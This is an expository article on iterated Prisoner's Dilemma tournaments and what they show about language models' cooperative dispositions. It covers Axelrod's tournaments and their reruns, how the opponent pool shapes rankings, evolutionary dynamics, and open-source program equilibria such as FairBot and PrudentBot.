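# Strategy tournaments between language-model agents as evidence about their cooperative dispositions

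## What is a strategy tournament, and what would a cooperative disposition be?

A strategy tournament is a contest in which researchers collect strategies for a game, play them against each other in pairs, and compare their points. The game is nearly always the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the format famous around 1980, using strategies written by people. Researchers have recently begun to enter large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, or programs written by these models. They often treat the results as signs of character, describing one model as cooperative and another as ruthless. Whether the results support that interpretation depends on what a tournament measures.

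### The game and its repetition

In a single round each player chooses to cooperate (C) or to defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Axelrod used these payoffs, and most later researchers have kept them:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 points each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 point each |

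The four payoffs are traditionally called the temptation to defect (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S = 0). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player scores more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S). But because R > P, two players who both defect score less than two who both cooperate. For the repeated game, researchers usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two players can't do as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating every round. With these payoffs, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

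When the game is repeated, a player can respond to what the other did earlier. Suppose that the game ends with probability w after every round, so that it lasts 1/w rounds on average, and that the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Cooperating throughout earns 3/w points on average. Defecting from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in every later round, for an average total of 4 + 1/w. Cooperating therefore does at least as well when w is no more than one half, so even a purely selfish player has reason to cooperate with this opponent if the game lasts two or more rounds on average. Mutual defection is also stable, because no strategy does better than defecting against a player who always defects. If both players know which round is the last, defection is best in that round. Defection in the last round then can't serve as a punishment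 for defecting in the round before, so defection is best there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Strategies as five numbers

Many of the best-known strategies are memory-one, meaning that each move after the first depends only on the previous round. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, describe such a strategy by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table below lists the player's own move first, so CD means "I cooperated and the other defected".

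| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Tit for Tat copies the opponent's last move. Grim is the unforgiving opponent in the calculation above. It needs to remember only the previous round, because once it has defected, its own last move is always a defection. Win-Stay Lose-Shift repeats its move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. Forgiver responds to a defection by defecting once, then cooperates again even if the opponent has defected a second time.

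The last four rows differ only in their last two columns. Any two of these strategies will cooperate with each other in every round, so an observer of the match could not tell them apart. They behave differently after a defection, for instance when noise (a small chance that an intended move is flipped) makes one player defect by accident. Two Grim players then defect for the rest of the game. Two Tit for Tat players alternate in retaliating, averaging 2.5 points each per round, until another accident. Two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players both defect once and then return to cooperation. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) named Forgiver in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, where players move in turn and two Forgivers repair an accident within three rounds. When both players move at once, as in most tournaments with language models, two Forgivers following the numbers in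 the table fall into the same alternation as two Tit for Tat players.

### From matches to a ranking, and from a ranking to selection

In a round robin every entry plays every other entry. Axelrod also had each one play a copy of itself and a player that moved at random, and ranked the entries by average payoff. A small example shows how the scoring works. Three entries play ten rounds against each of the three, themselves included, and the cells give the points of the entry on the left:

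| | vs. always cooperate | vs. always defect | vs. Tit for Tat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 | 74 |
| **Tit for Tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 69 |

The always-defect strategy wins. If Grim replaces always cooperate, Tit for Tat and Grim tie at 69 points and always defect drops to last with 38. Always defect plays exactly as before, but the opponent pool, meaning the set of entries that a player meets and the share of each, has changed. Leaving out matches between a strategy and its own copy would also change the scores, lowering Tit for Tat's by 30 points and always defect's by only 10. Pal and colleagues ran their tournaments both with and without these matches.

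Some researchers go on to let the successful entries spread. The standard model for very large populations is the replicator equation, which Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, set out as follows:

*growth of a type's share = its share × (its payoff − the mean payoff in the population)*

Types that earn more than the mean grow as a share of the population, and the others shrink. Payoffs depend on which other types are present, so they change as the shares do. If the three entries in the table start with equal shares, always defect, which won the round robin, grows fastest at first, at the expense of always cooperate. But its high score came from playing against always cooperate, so as that type shrinks, Tit for Tat overtakes always defect, whose share then falls towards zero.

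The starting mixture of strategies can also decide the outcome. Zagorsky and colleagues ran the replicator equation on 26 simple strategies, with noise, from many random mixtures. When cooperating gave the other player three times what the cooperator gave up, 77% of the runs ended in a cooperative mixture that Forgiver dominated, 18% in a population of Grim and 5% in universal defection.

For small populations, researchers often use the Moran process. Each step copies one individual, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, which rises with its payoff in the game, and removes another at random. This repeats until only one type is left. Because these choices are random, a type with higher payoffs can disappear, and a lone newcomer with no advantage takes over a population of N individuals with probability 1/N.

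### Three ways for a language model to enter

The most direct way to enter a language model in a tournament is to have it choose every move. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) gave each model the rules, the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after each round and the record of earlier moves. The prompt told the model to maximise its total score and asked it to give some reasoning and then choose C (cooperate) or D (defect). This method shows how the model plays, but only in the situations its opponents create. If no opponent defects, for example, the results don't show whether the model would forgive a defection.

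Alternatively, the model writes a complete strategy before play begins, and code then plays it without the model. Pal and colleagues describe an experiment by Willis and colleagues, who told GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to take an aggressive, neutral or cooperative attitude, asked for strategies in ordinary language, and had the model turn each one into a Python function. Researchers can run as many matches as they like this way, but they are observing how the model writes a policy under instructions, which is quite different from observing how it plays.

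In an open-source game, the model writes a program that receives the opponent's source code before the program acts. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models write and revise such programs over several rounds. Because a program can read its opponent's code, it can cooperate only with opponents that will cooperate back. This makes possible a program equilibrium, which is a set of programs where no player gains by changing only their own program.

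Pal and colleagues used a method between having models play the game and having them write strategies. They asked each of five models 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each of the four outcomes, turned the answers into the five probabilities, and calculated how the resulting strategies would fare against one another.

### Four results that can come apart

Tournament studies report some or all of four measures for each entry: its payoff rank, its cooperation rate, its responses to each previous outcome, and its survival under selection. These are easy to confuse, but in the example above, always defect ranked first in payoff and last in both cooperation rate (zero) and survival.

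In real tournaments, rank tracks cooperation more closely, but still imperfectly. When Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the surviving programs in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, an entry that cooperated in 95.4% of its moves ranked 12th of 63, and one that cooperated in 80.2% ranked 5th. Tit for Tat won, with 92.2%. A high rank shows that an entry earned many points from the opponents it met. A player that cares only about its own score will cooperate if those opponents punish defection, because it needs to cooperate to earn points. The same player will exploit easy victims if the pool contains them, and may rank higher still.

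The cooperation rate, the share of a player's moves that are cooperative, also depends on the other players, though it looks like a more direct measure. Over ten rounds, Tit for Tat cooperates on every move against a player that always cooperates and on only the first move against one that always defects, while following the same rule. People's rates also vary with the conditions of play. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human players cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when partners were shuffled.

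An agent's responses to each outcome reveal more about its strategy than its overall cooperation rate does. In Pal and colleagues' basic experiment, GPT-4o cooperated in all 50 trials both in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and never after any other outcome, which is exactly the Grim strategy. Claude Sonnet 4 always responded as Forgiver would. When the researchers had the models play real matches of "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round, so GPT-4o and Claude both had cooperation rates of 100%, even though they treat a defector very differently. Payne and Alloui-Cros instead estimated response frequencies from real matches. Pal and colleagues object that, because those models could see up to 20 earlier moves, the frequencies are averages over many different histories and do not give the strategy itself.

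### What a claim about disposition adds

A cooperative disposition here means a model's stable tendency to choose the mutually beneficial action, at some sacrifice or risk to itself, across different opponents, wordings and games. A model can therefore cooperate on some occasions without having a cooperative disposition.

The clause about cost matters because much cooperation in repeated games loses the player no points. Against Grim, in a long game with no known end, a player scores most by cooperating. Cooperating lowers the player's score in a game played once, in a final round that both players know to be final, or against an opponent who will never retaliate, where each cooperative move gives up 2 points. A cooperative player acts differently from a competent selfish one only in such cases.

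Stability across opponents requires an agent to follow the same rule with each of them and to keep offering cooperation to partners who return it. Its cooperation rate can still vary between opponents, as Tit for Tat's does.

Some changes to a prompt's wording give the model a new task, while others only rename its options. The instruction "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five of Pal and colleagues' models defect almost without exception, but it sets a new task, so obeying it is weak evidence of how a model acts without such an instruction. Renaming the options leaves the task unchanged. Yet in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time when the options were called Cooperate and Defect, and all four models played an erratic mixture when the names were changed to Circle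 and Square. A tendency that depends on the word "cooperate" is a poor candidate for a disposition, even if it produces a high rate of cooperation.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) argues that researchers can't distinguish behavior specific to one game from a general disposition if they study only the Prisoner's Dilemma and a few related games. Affonso therefore tested 25 models on 38 games, including games of trust, fairness and bargaining.

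Research on people gives some idea of how much consistency to expect. Psychologists and economists use the term "cooperative phenotype" for a lasting willingness to give something up to benefit others. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, found evidence for it among more than 7,000 people in four countries. Norwegians who had given nothing in two games cooperated at a rate of about 30% some four months later, compared with roughly 50% for those who had given something. But the links between games were weak. In the Norwegian data, choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma correlated at 0.13 with contributions to a common pool, and at a statistically insignificant 0.05 with gifts to a stranger. A person's choice in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore a poor guide to how they will behave in another game, and there is no obvious reason to assume that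 a language model's choice is a better one.

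## How much does the choice of opponents decide who wins?

In the three-entry round robin above, replacing one opponent moved the "always defect" strategy from first place to last. A single opponent should matter less in a tournament with more entries. Axelrod's two contests are a good test of this, because later researchers have recalculated both with different opponents, rules and random numbers.

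### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod (1980) described the first tournament in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Fourteen entrants, most of them experts in game theory, sent programs, and a program that played at random brought the field to 15. Each match lasted 200 rounds, and two players who always cooperated would get 600 points each. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest program and won with an average of 504 points per match.

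The eight highest-ranked programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for a program that never defects first. They almost always cooperated with each other and earned nearly identical scores from those matches, so their order depended on how they scored against the other programs. Downing, which finished tenth, affected that order most. It estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after a cooperation and after a defection, then chose the move it expected to earn more points. It initially assumed that its moves would not affect its opponent's, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for Tat's replies quickly led Downing to cooperate. Tit for Tat earned 597 points from that match, while third-place Nydegger earned only 158 against Downing.

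Tit for Tat's famous win depended on the presence of Downing, an entry that was never in contention. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the complete matrix of scores, so the result can be recalculated without Downing. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered Tit for Tat.) With Downing's matches removed, Nydegger wins with an average of 509 points and Tit for Tat comes second with 498.

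Rapoport and his co-authors also changed the format by dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five and sending the winner of each group to a final. They repeated this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit for Tat won 11% of these tournaments, while the programs that had come second and sixth in the original won 30% and 25%. This result is less damaging to Tit for Tat than it looks, because tiny differences decided the finals. The finalists were mostly nice programs, whose total scores against the eight nice programs all lie between 4,789 and 4,794. But the result confirms that Tit for Tat won the original tournament because of how it handled programs that were not nice.

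*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes a second tournament, whose entrants had received Axelrod's detailed analysis of these results. The tournament had 63 programs, counting the random player, and the players did not know how long a match would last. Tit for Tat won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, and fourteen of the bottom fifteen were not. Axelrod concluded that a successful player is nice, retaliates promptly, forgives after retaliating, and is simple enough for its opponents to understand. It also does not try to outscore its opponent, and Tit for Tat never outscores an opponent.

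Yet some lessons of the first tournament did not hold in the second. Axelrod had calculated that Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. In the second, it came 24th. One of its new opponents was Tester, a program that defects in the first round. If the opponent retaliates, Tester cooperates once and then plays Tit for Tat. Otherwise, it soon starts defecting every other round. Tit for Two Tats never retaliates against Tester, because Tester never defects twice in a row.

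Axelrod recognized that the mix of entries mattered, and constructed six hypothetical tournaments that gave extra weight to different types of opponent. Tit for Tat won five and came second in the other. But these tournaments only reweighted the existing entries, so they could not show how Tit for Tat would do against other kinds of programs.

### How the pool enters the score

Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gave a short argument that no strategy is best against every opponent. As noted above, a player does best to defect against always defect and, in a long game, to cooperate with Grim. But it must choose its first move before it has seen anything of its opponent, so no strategy can do both. A tournament score is always an average over particular opponents:

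*score of an entry = sum over all opponents of (the opponent's share of the pool × the entry's payoff against that opponent)*

The payoffs in this formula depend only on the two strategies and the rules of the game, while the shares depend on who entered. In an ordinary round robin every entry has the same share, so adding up the payoffs gives the same ranking as averaging them.

Suppose that Forgiver, Grim and always defect play very long games, so that the first few rounds hardly count, and that each also plays a copy of itself. The organizers then add two copies of always cooperate. The cells give the average points per round of the entry on the left:

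| | vs. Forgiver | vs. Grim | vs. always defect | Total, three entries | vs. each always cooperate | Total, five entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forgiver** | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 3 | 12.5 |
| **Grim** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 13 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 3 | 0 | – | 3 | 12 |

Against an opponent that always defects, Forgiver alternates between cooperating and defecting. When Forgiver cooperates, it earns 0 and the opponent earns 5. When it defects, both earn 1. Grim defects against the same opponent from the second round on, so both players earn 1 in each of those rounds.

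Grim wins the three-entry tournament and always defect comes last. Adding two entries that never retaliate gives Forgiver and Grim 6 more points each, but it gives always defect 10 more, which puts it in first place. With only one added, Grim and always defect would tie at 10 points. The original three strategies get the same results against each other in both tournaments, so the ranking changes only because always defect gains more points by exploiting the added entries.

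Grim's cooperation rate also rises, from 67% to 80%, though its rule is unchanged. It cooperates in every round with Forgiver and with its own copy, and almost never with always defect. It therefore cooperates with two of the three opponents in the smaller pool and four of the five in the larger one.

### Running the second tournament again

The pool in this example is tiny and its members are extreme. Knight and colleagues tested a real pool by running Axelrod's second tournament 25,000 times with the original programs. Like Axelrod, they used five fixed match lengths between 63 and 308 rounds. Some of the programs make random choices, so the results vary from run to run. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, identified by its file name k42r, won about 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so a different program might well have won against the same opponents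 with different random numbers.

Borufsen's program, which came third in 1980, mostly plays Tit for Tat, but it has ways to escape alternating retaliation and mutual defection. Every 25 rounds it checks whether its opponent seems to be moving at random or defecting most of the time, and if so it starts to defect.

The rest of the ranking was fairly stable. Forty of the 63 programs changed places, most by only one to three positions. A program called Champion fell from second to 12th. Knight and colleagues had corrected an error in its code that could let a counter carry over from one match to the next, but they could not establish whether the error had affected the original result.

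The programs cooperated 75% of the time on average, and only those near the bottom of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Many entrants knew how well Tit for Tat had done and wrote programs that would cooperate with it. Knight and colleagues conclude that these conditions especially favored Tit for Tat.

The field was also less varied than its size suggests. Axelrod found that an entry's scores against only five of the 63 programs were enough to predict its overall average almost perfectly. The linear formula he fitted accounted for 97.9% of the variation in average scores. Knight and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to their reruns and accounted for 95.7%:

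*average score ≈ 0.79 + 0.23 × score against S6 + 0.19 × score against Reversed State Transition + 0.11 × score against Tranquilizer + 0.07 × score against Ruler + 0.06 × score against Tester*

Tranquilizer, like Tester, probes for weakness, but it builds up a record of mutual cooperation before trying an occasional defection. Adding a sixth opponent to the formula improved its predictions very little. The fit probably overstates somewhat how well results against the five programs predict overall scores, because Axelrod identified the programs from those same scores. Results against five opponents picked in advance might predict less accurately. Even so, most of the 63 matchups added little information about the rankings. A language-model tournament with many entries could have the same problem, especially if most entries are variations on a few familiar strategies.

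### New entrants, noise and a larger field

Knight and colleagues also tested what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They took 209 strategies from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library, and added every possible set of one, two, three or four of them to the original field, which produced nearly 79 million tournaments. Tit for Tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four, and k42r won most of the others. The newcomers never won more than 2%.

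This makes Tit for Tat look very robust, but four newcomers make up only 6% of a field of 67, so they have little weight in anyone's score. Larger changes had larger effects:

| Field | Mean cooperation rate | Winner | Tit for Tat's rank | k42r's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 63 programs | 75% | Tit for Tat | 1st | 2nd |
| The same programs with 1% noise | 65% | Another original program | Below 10th | 10th |
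| The original programs plus those from a 2012 tournament by Stewart and Plotkin | 73% | A generous memory-one strategy | 4th | 2nd |
| The original programs plus the library (272 in all) | 63% | A trained strategy | Below 16th | 16th |

Adding noise changes how the same programs rank, because those that recover from accidental defections do better. The winner under noise cooperated in 61% of its moves, slightly below the field's average, while Tit for Tat cooperated in 70%. Knight and colleagues point out that this test is not entirely fair to the original entrants, many of whom would have written more forgiving programs if the rules had included noise.

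Researchers had trained 11 of the top 16 strategies in the field of 272 with optimization algorithms instead of designing them by hand. These trained strategies cooperated with each other and exploited weaker opponents. Knight and colleagues found that these strategies fit different principles from Axelrod's. One is to be "a little envious", where Axelrod had advised against envy. Another is to adapt to how cooperative the rest of the field is. Some of the older programs did better when the larger field was also noisy. The best of them ranked 5th with 1% noise and 3rd with 5%.

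Tit for Tat's cooperation rate varied along with its rank. It was 92% in the rerun of the original tournament, 89% when Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies, and 73% in Stewart and Plotkin's own tournament. The same four-line rule differed by 19 percentage points because it met different opponents, and a gap that large between two language models would look like a clear difference in character.

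### Letting selection choose the opponents

Researchers can avoid relying on whichever opponents happen to enter by letting successful strategies multiply, so that each entry increasingly meets other successful ones. Axelrod tried this with the programs from the second tournament, giving each one copies in the next generation in proportion to its score. Tit for Tat led from the beginning and was still growing faster than any other program after 1,000 generations. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations. But like the always-defect strategy in the earlier example of selection, it depended on weak opponents, and it was extinct by the thousandth generation.

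Axelrod's simulation removes strategies that succeed only against weak opponents, but it never introduces new ones, so the result still depends on which strategies it starts with. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that when new strategies can keep appearing and matches are likely enough to continue, no strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can resist every possible sequence of newcomers.

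The argument relies on indirect invasion, in which one new strategy makes it possible for another to spread. If everyone in a population plays Tit for Tat and matches are long enough, always defect can't spread. Always cooperate can enter, though, because it behaves exactly like Tit for Tat when everyone else cooperates and earns the same payoff. Its share can then drift upward by chance. In very long games, always defect earns 5 points a round against always cooperate and about 1 against Tit for Tat. If x is the share of always cooperate, a rare defector earns about 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x, compared with 3 for everyone else. Once x exceeds one half, always defect can take over.

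A population of defectors can also be invaded. Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move, behaves just like always defect in such a population, so it can spread by chance. If Suspicious Tit for Tat becomes common enough, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent can invade. This strategy loses the first round, but both players cooperate from the second round on.

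In a later paper, *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), the same researchers simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players, with no fixed limit on the complexity of their strategies. The populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection, as the theory predicts. The theorem doesn't determine how long each period lasts, and García and van Veelen argue that the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise than on how sophisticated the strategies are. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) contains a related proof for memory-one strategies. If such a strategy chooses its next move partly at random both after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection, some other strategy can always invade it with an advantage.

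A strategy can also be good at taking over a population but worse at defending one. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) tested a large library of strategies in the Moran process. Strategies trained to score as many points as possible were among the best at spreading from a single individual, but worse at resisting newcomers than strategies trained for the Moran process.

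### Making a ranking less dependent on the pool

Scores from different studies would be comparable if every study used the same reference opponents. *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) introduced the Axelrod-Python library, which then contained 136 strategies and can supply such a pool. Before it existed, researchers often tested new strategies against small, unrepresentative sets of opponents, which Knight and colleagues blame for biased conclusions. A shared pool would still give every study the same bias. If all studies used the five-entry pool from the example above, they would all conclude that always defect is better than Grim. Developers can also tune strategies to a public pool, and those strategies may not score as well against other opponents.

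Researchers can guard against such tuning by holding back some opponents until the strategies are final. Tit for Two Tats illustrates the benefit, since it would have won against the opponents Axelrod had already published but came 24th against new ones. Held-out opponents are most useful when they differ in kind from the public ones. Another 20 programs closely resembling Tit for Tat would have revealed little about how Tit for Two Tats handles Tester.

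Publishing the full payoff matrix takes almost no effort and lets readers choose their own weights. They can drop an opponent, as in the recalculation without Downing, double its share, or start a selection process from any mixture. A matrix of cooperation rates for each pair is just as useful for judging dispositions, because Grim's rates against the original three opponents are the same in both versions of the example, while its average differs. The matrix has no data on opponents that nobody entered, and readers still have to decide which weights are appropriate.

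*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, which derives the opponents' weights from the tournament results. The method finds a mixture of entries that no other mixture beats on average, or the most even one if there are several. Each entry's rating is its average result against that mixture. Adding duplicate entries doesn't affect the ratings of the others.

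In one example with three agents, A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A. Ordinary averages rate all three equally. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average and lowers A's, because B now beats two opponents and A loses to two. Nash averaging gives each of the original three agents a weight of one third. When the copy is added, Nash averaging splits C's third between the two copies, and all the ratings stay equal.

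Balduzzi and colleagues designed the method for contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is not one of these. One way to apply it anyway is to use the difference between the two players' scores, but then mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count as zero, so the data no longer reflect the benefit of cooperating. In the pool of Forgiver, Grim, always defect and always cooperate, the resulting mixture is half Grim and half always defect. These two tie for first place, followed by Forgiver and then always cooperate, however many copies of always cooperate there are. Tit for Tat could never get a positive rating with this method, because it never outscores an opponent. When Rapoport and colleagues ranked the programs in Axelrod's first tournament by the number of opponents they outscored, Tit for Tat came last, and the new ranking had almost no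 correlation with the ranking by points.

Balduzzi and colleagues have a second version of the method for agents that perform tasks, which a researcher could apply to a tournament by treating each opponent as a task. This version gives most weight to the tasks on which the agents do worst. In the same pool, it gives all of the weight to always defect, against which no entry can earn more than 1 point a round. Grim and always defect again tie for first, and how well an entry cooperates with willing partners has no effect on its rating. Balduzzi and colleagues call the Nash approach "a harsh master" and add that it takes control away from the user and is only as good as the data. They also show that a small change in the results can cause a sudden jump in the weights.

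More recent methods also work in games where one side's gain need not be the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) presents a rating that ignores duplicates in games of any kind, and notes that earlier attempts to extend Nash averaging to such games could not guarantee this property. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, rating them in a three-player game over prompts and models, with another language model judging the answers. These methods suit the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma better than Nash averaging does, but they still derive their weights from the strategic structure of the pool rather than from how often a player would meet each opponent in practice.

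Whether duplicate opponents should count depends on what the pool represents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a method which ignores copies of a task prevents users from giving some tasks more weight, and may judge agents on only a few tasks even when data on many are available. The same objection applies to opponents. If a researcher adds ten copies of Tit for Tat to a tournament for convenience, those copies should not affect the ranking. But if most of the agents a model will meet in deployment play Tit for Tat, the copies should count, and the researcher should match each strategy's share of the pool to its expected share in deployment.

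## How can programs that read each other cooperate, and did they in human tournaments?

In Axelrod's tournaments, a program learned about its opponent only from the opponent's earlier moves. In an open-source game, a program can read its opponent's code before moving and tell whether the opponent will reciprocate, so cooperation becomes possible even in a single-round game.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium in 2004. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines it for players who each pick a program from a common set. Every program in the set stops and returns a move whatever program it faces, and the two moves determine the payoffs as usual. Choosing a program is therefore a game in itself, and a pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain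 by switching programs while the other player's stayed the same.

Two programs that always defect form such an equilibrium, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium in an ordinary one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The open-source game has other equilibria, because a player who switches programs may also change the opponent's move.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest program that achieves cooperation compares the opponent's code with its own. It cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate and earn 3 points each. If one player replaces their copy with a different program, the remaining copy defects. The replacement then earns 1 point if it defects and 0 if it cooperates, so neither player can score higher by switching.

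This equilibrium is fragile because the comparison doesn't take into account what the code does. Two programs with the same rule will defect against each other if one has a renamed variable or an extra space. Players who think of the rule independently will almost certainly write it differently, so they have to agree on one text in advance.

### Cooperating after finding a proof

A less brittle program would examine how the opponent's code behaves. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied one such program, FairBot. It cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Because the system proves only true statements, FairBot cooperates only when its opponent does too, so no opponent can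 exploit it.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, although each does so only if it can prove that the other will. They don't need an endless chain of proofs about proofs, because of a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let φ be the statement "both programs cooperate with each other". If φ had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and φ would be true. This reasoning relies only on the two programs' code, so the formal system can carry it out too and prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true". Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove such a statement about φ, it can also prove φ. So a proof of φ exists, both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate. The programs don't need to have the same text, as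 long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other does.

The theorem has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then φ is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can verify that proof and combine this fact with L to prove φ. We already know that if φ has a proof, φ is true. This shows that if L has a proof, φ is true, which is what L states. L therefore has a proof, and φ follows.

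Programs do worse with a rule that sounds more trusting, which is to cooperate unless they find a proof that their opponent will defect. The argument above still works with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, so two copies of a program with this rule defect against each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell left open in 2022 what happens when this trusting program meets one that demands a proof of cooperation, and Duclaux and colleagues used the same symmetry to settle the question. Exchanging the two actions throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length, and exchanging them in either program gives the other, so one program must cooperate and the other defect. No opponent can exploit the program that demands proof, so the trusting program cooperates and gets exploited.

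### Limits on the length of proofs

FairBot has no limit on the length of the proofs it considers, so an unsuccessful search would never end. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", considers only proofs of up to k symbols. If k is too small for the proof of mutual cooperation, two DupocBots defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell proved that two DupocBots cooperate once k is large enough. The proof that the bots search for has to mention k, but it doesn't have to reproduce the search, so its length grows much more slowly than k.

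The limit on proof length causes trouble when one program needs to prove that another program's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proven statement would be false. The program therefore defects, but no proof of this fits within k symbols, since the search would have found it. A proof that the search fails would also show that the program defects, so proving that a search fails can take more symbols than the search allows.

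Barasz and colleagues proposed PrudentBot as a less generous version of FairBot. FairBot earns 3 points against a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and earn 5. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass both tests.

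For FairBot to pass the second test, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot will find no proof that a defector cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove this without proving its own consistency, since an inconsistent system would prove everything, including that defectors cooperate. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in a stronger system that also assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this solution doesn't work for a program with a limit on proof length. The only option is to raise the limit, and by how much is an open question.

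The table shows the move of the program on the left, assuming no limit on the length of proofs:

| | vs. always cooperate | vs. always defect | vs. its own copy | vs. FairBot | vs. PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact-copy program** | D | D | C | D | D |
| **FairBot** | C | D | C | C | C |
| **PrudentBot** | D | D | C | C | C |

In a tournament containing only FairBot and PrudentBot, both programs would cooperate 100% of the time. Neither would lose points by cooperating, because if it defected, the other would defect too. An author who cared only about their own score could therefore submit either one. The programs differ only when they meet an unconditional cooperator. FairBot cooperates with it and scores 2 points less than PrudentBot, which defects.

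### Cooperating after a simulation

A program can also predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code. If both programs do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on forever. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

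When two copies of this program meet, every simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The chain is therefore certain to end, on average after 1/ε runs (20 if ε is 5%). The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

This slightly lowers the program's score against opponents that always defect. It earns 1 − ε points on average instead of 1, and the defector earns 1 + 4ε. If ε is too large, even an opponent that usually cooperates can gain from occasional defections. Suppose the opponent defects with a small probability d. It gains about 2d points from its own defections, but the program copies defections with probability (1 − ε)d, and the opponent loses 3 points each time. The opponent has no net gain from defecting as long as 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, so ε can be at most one third.

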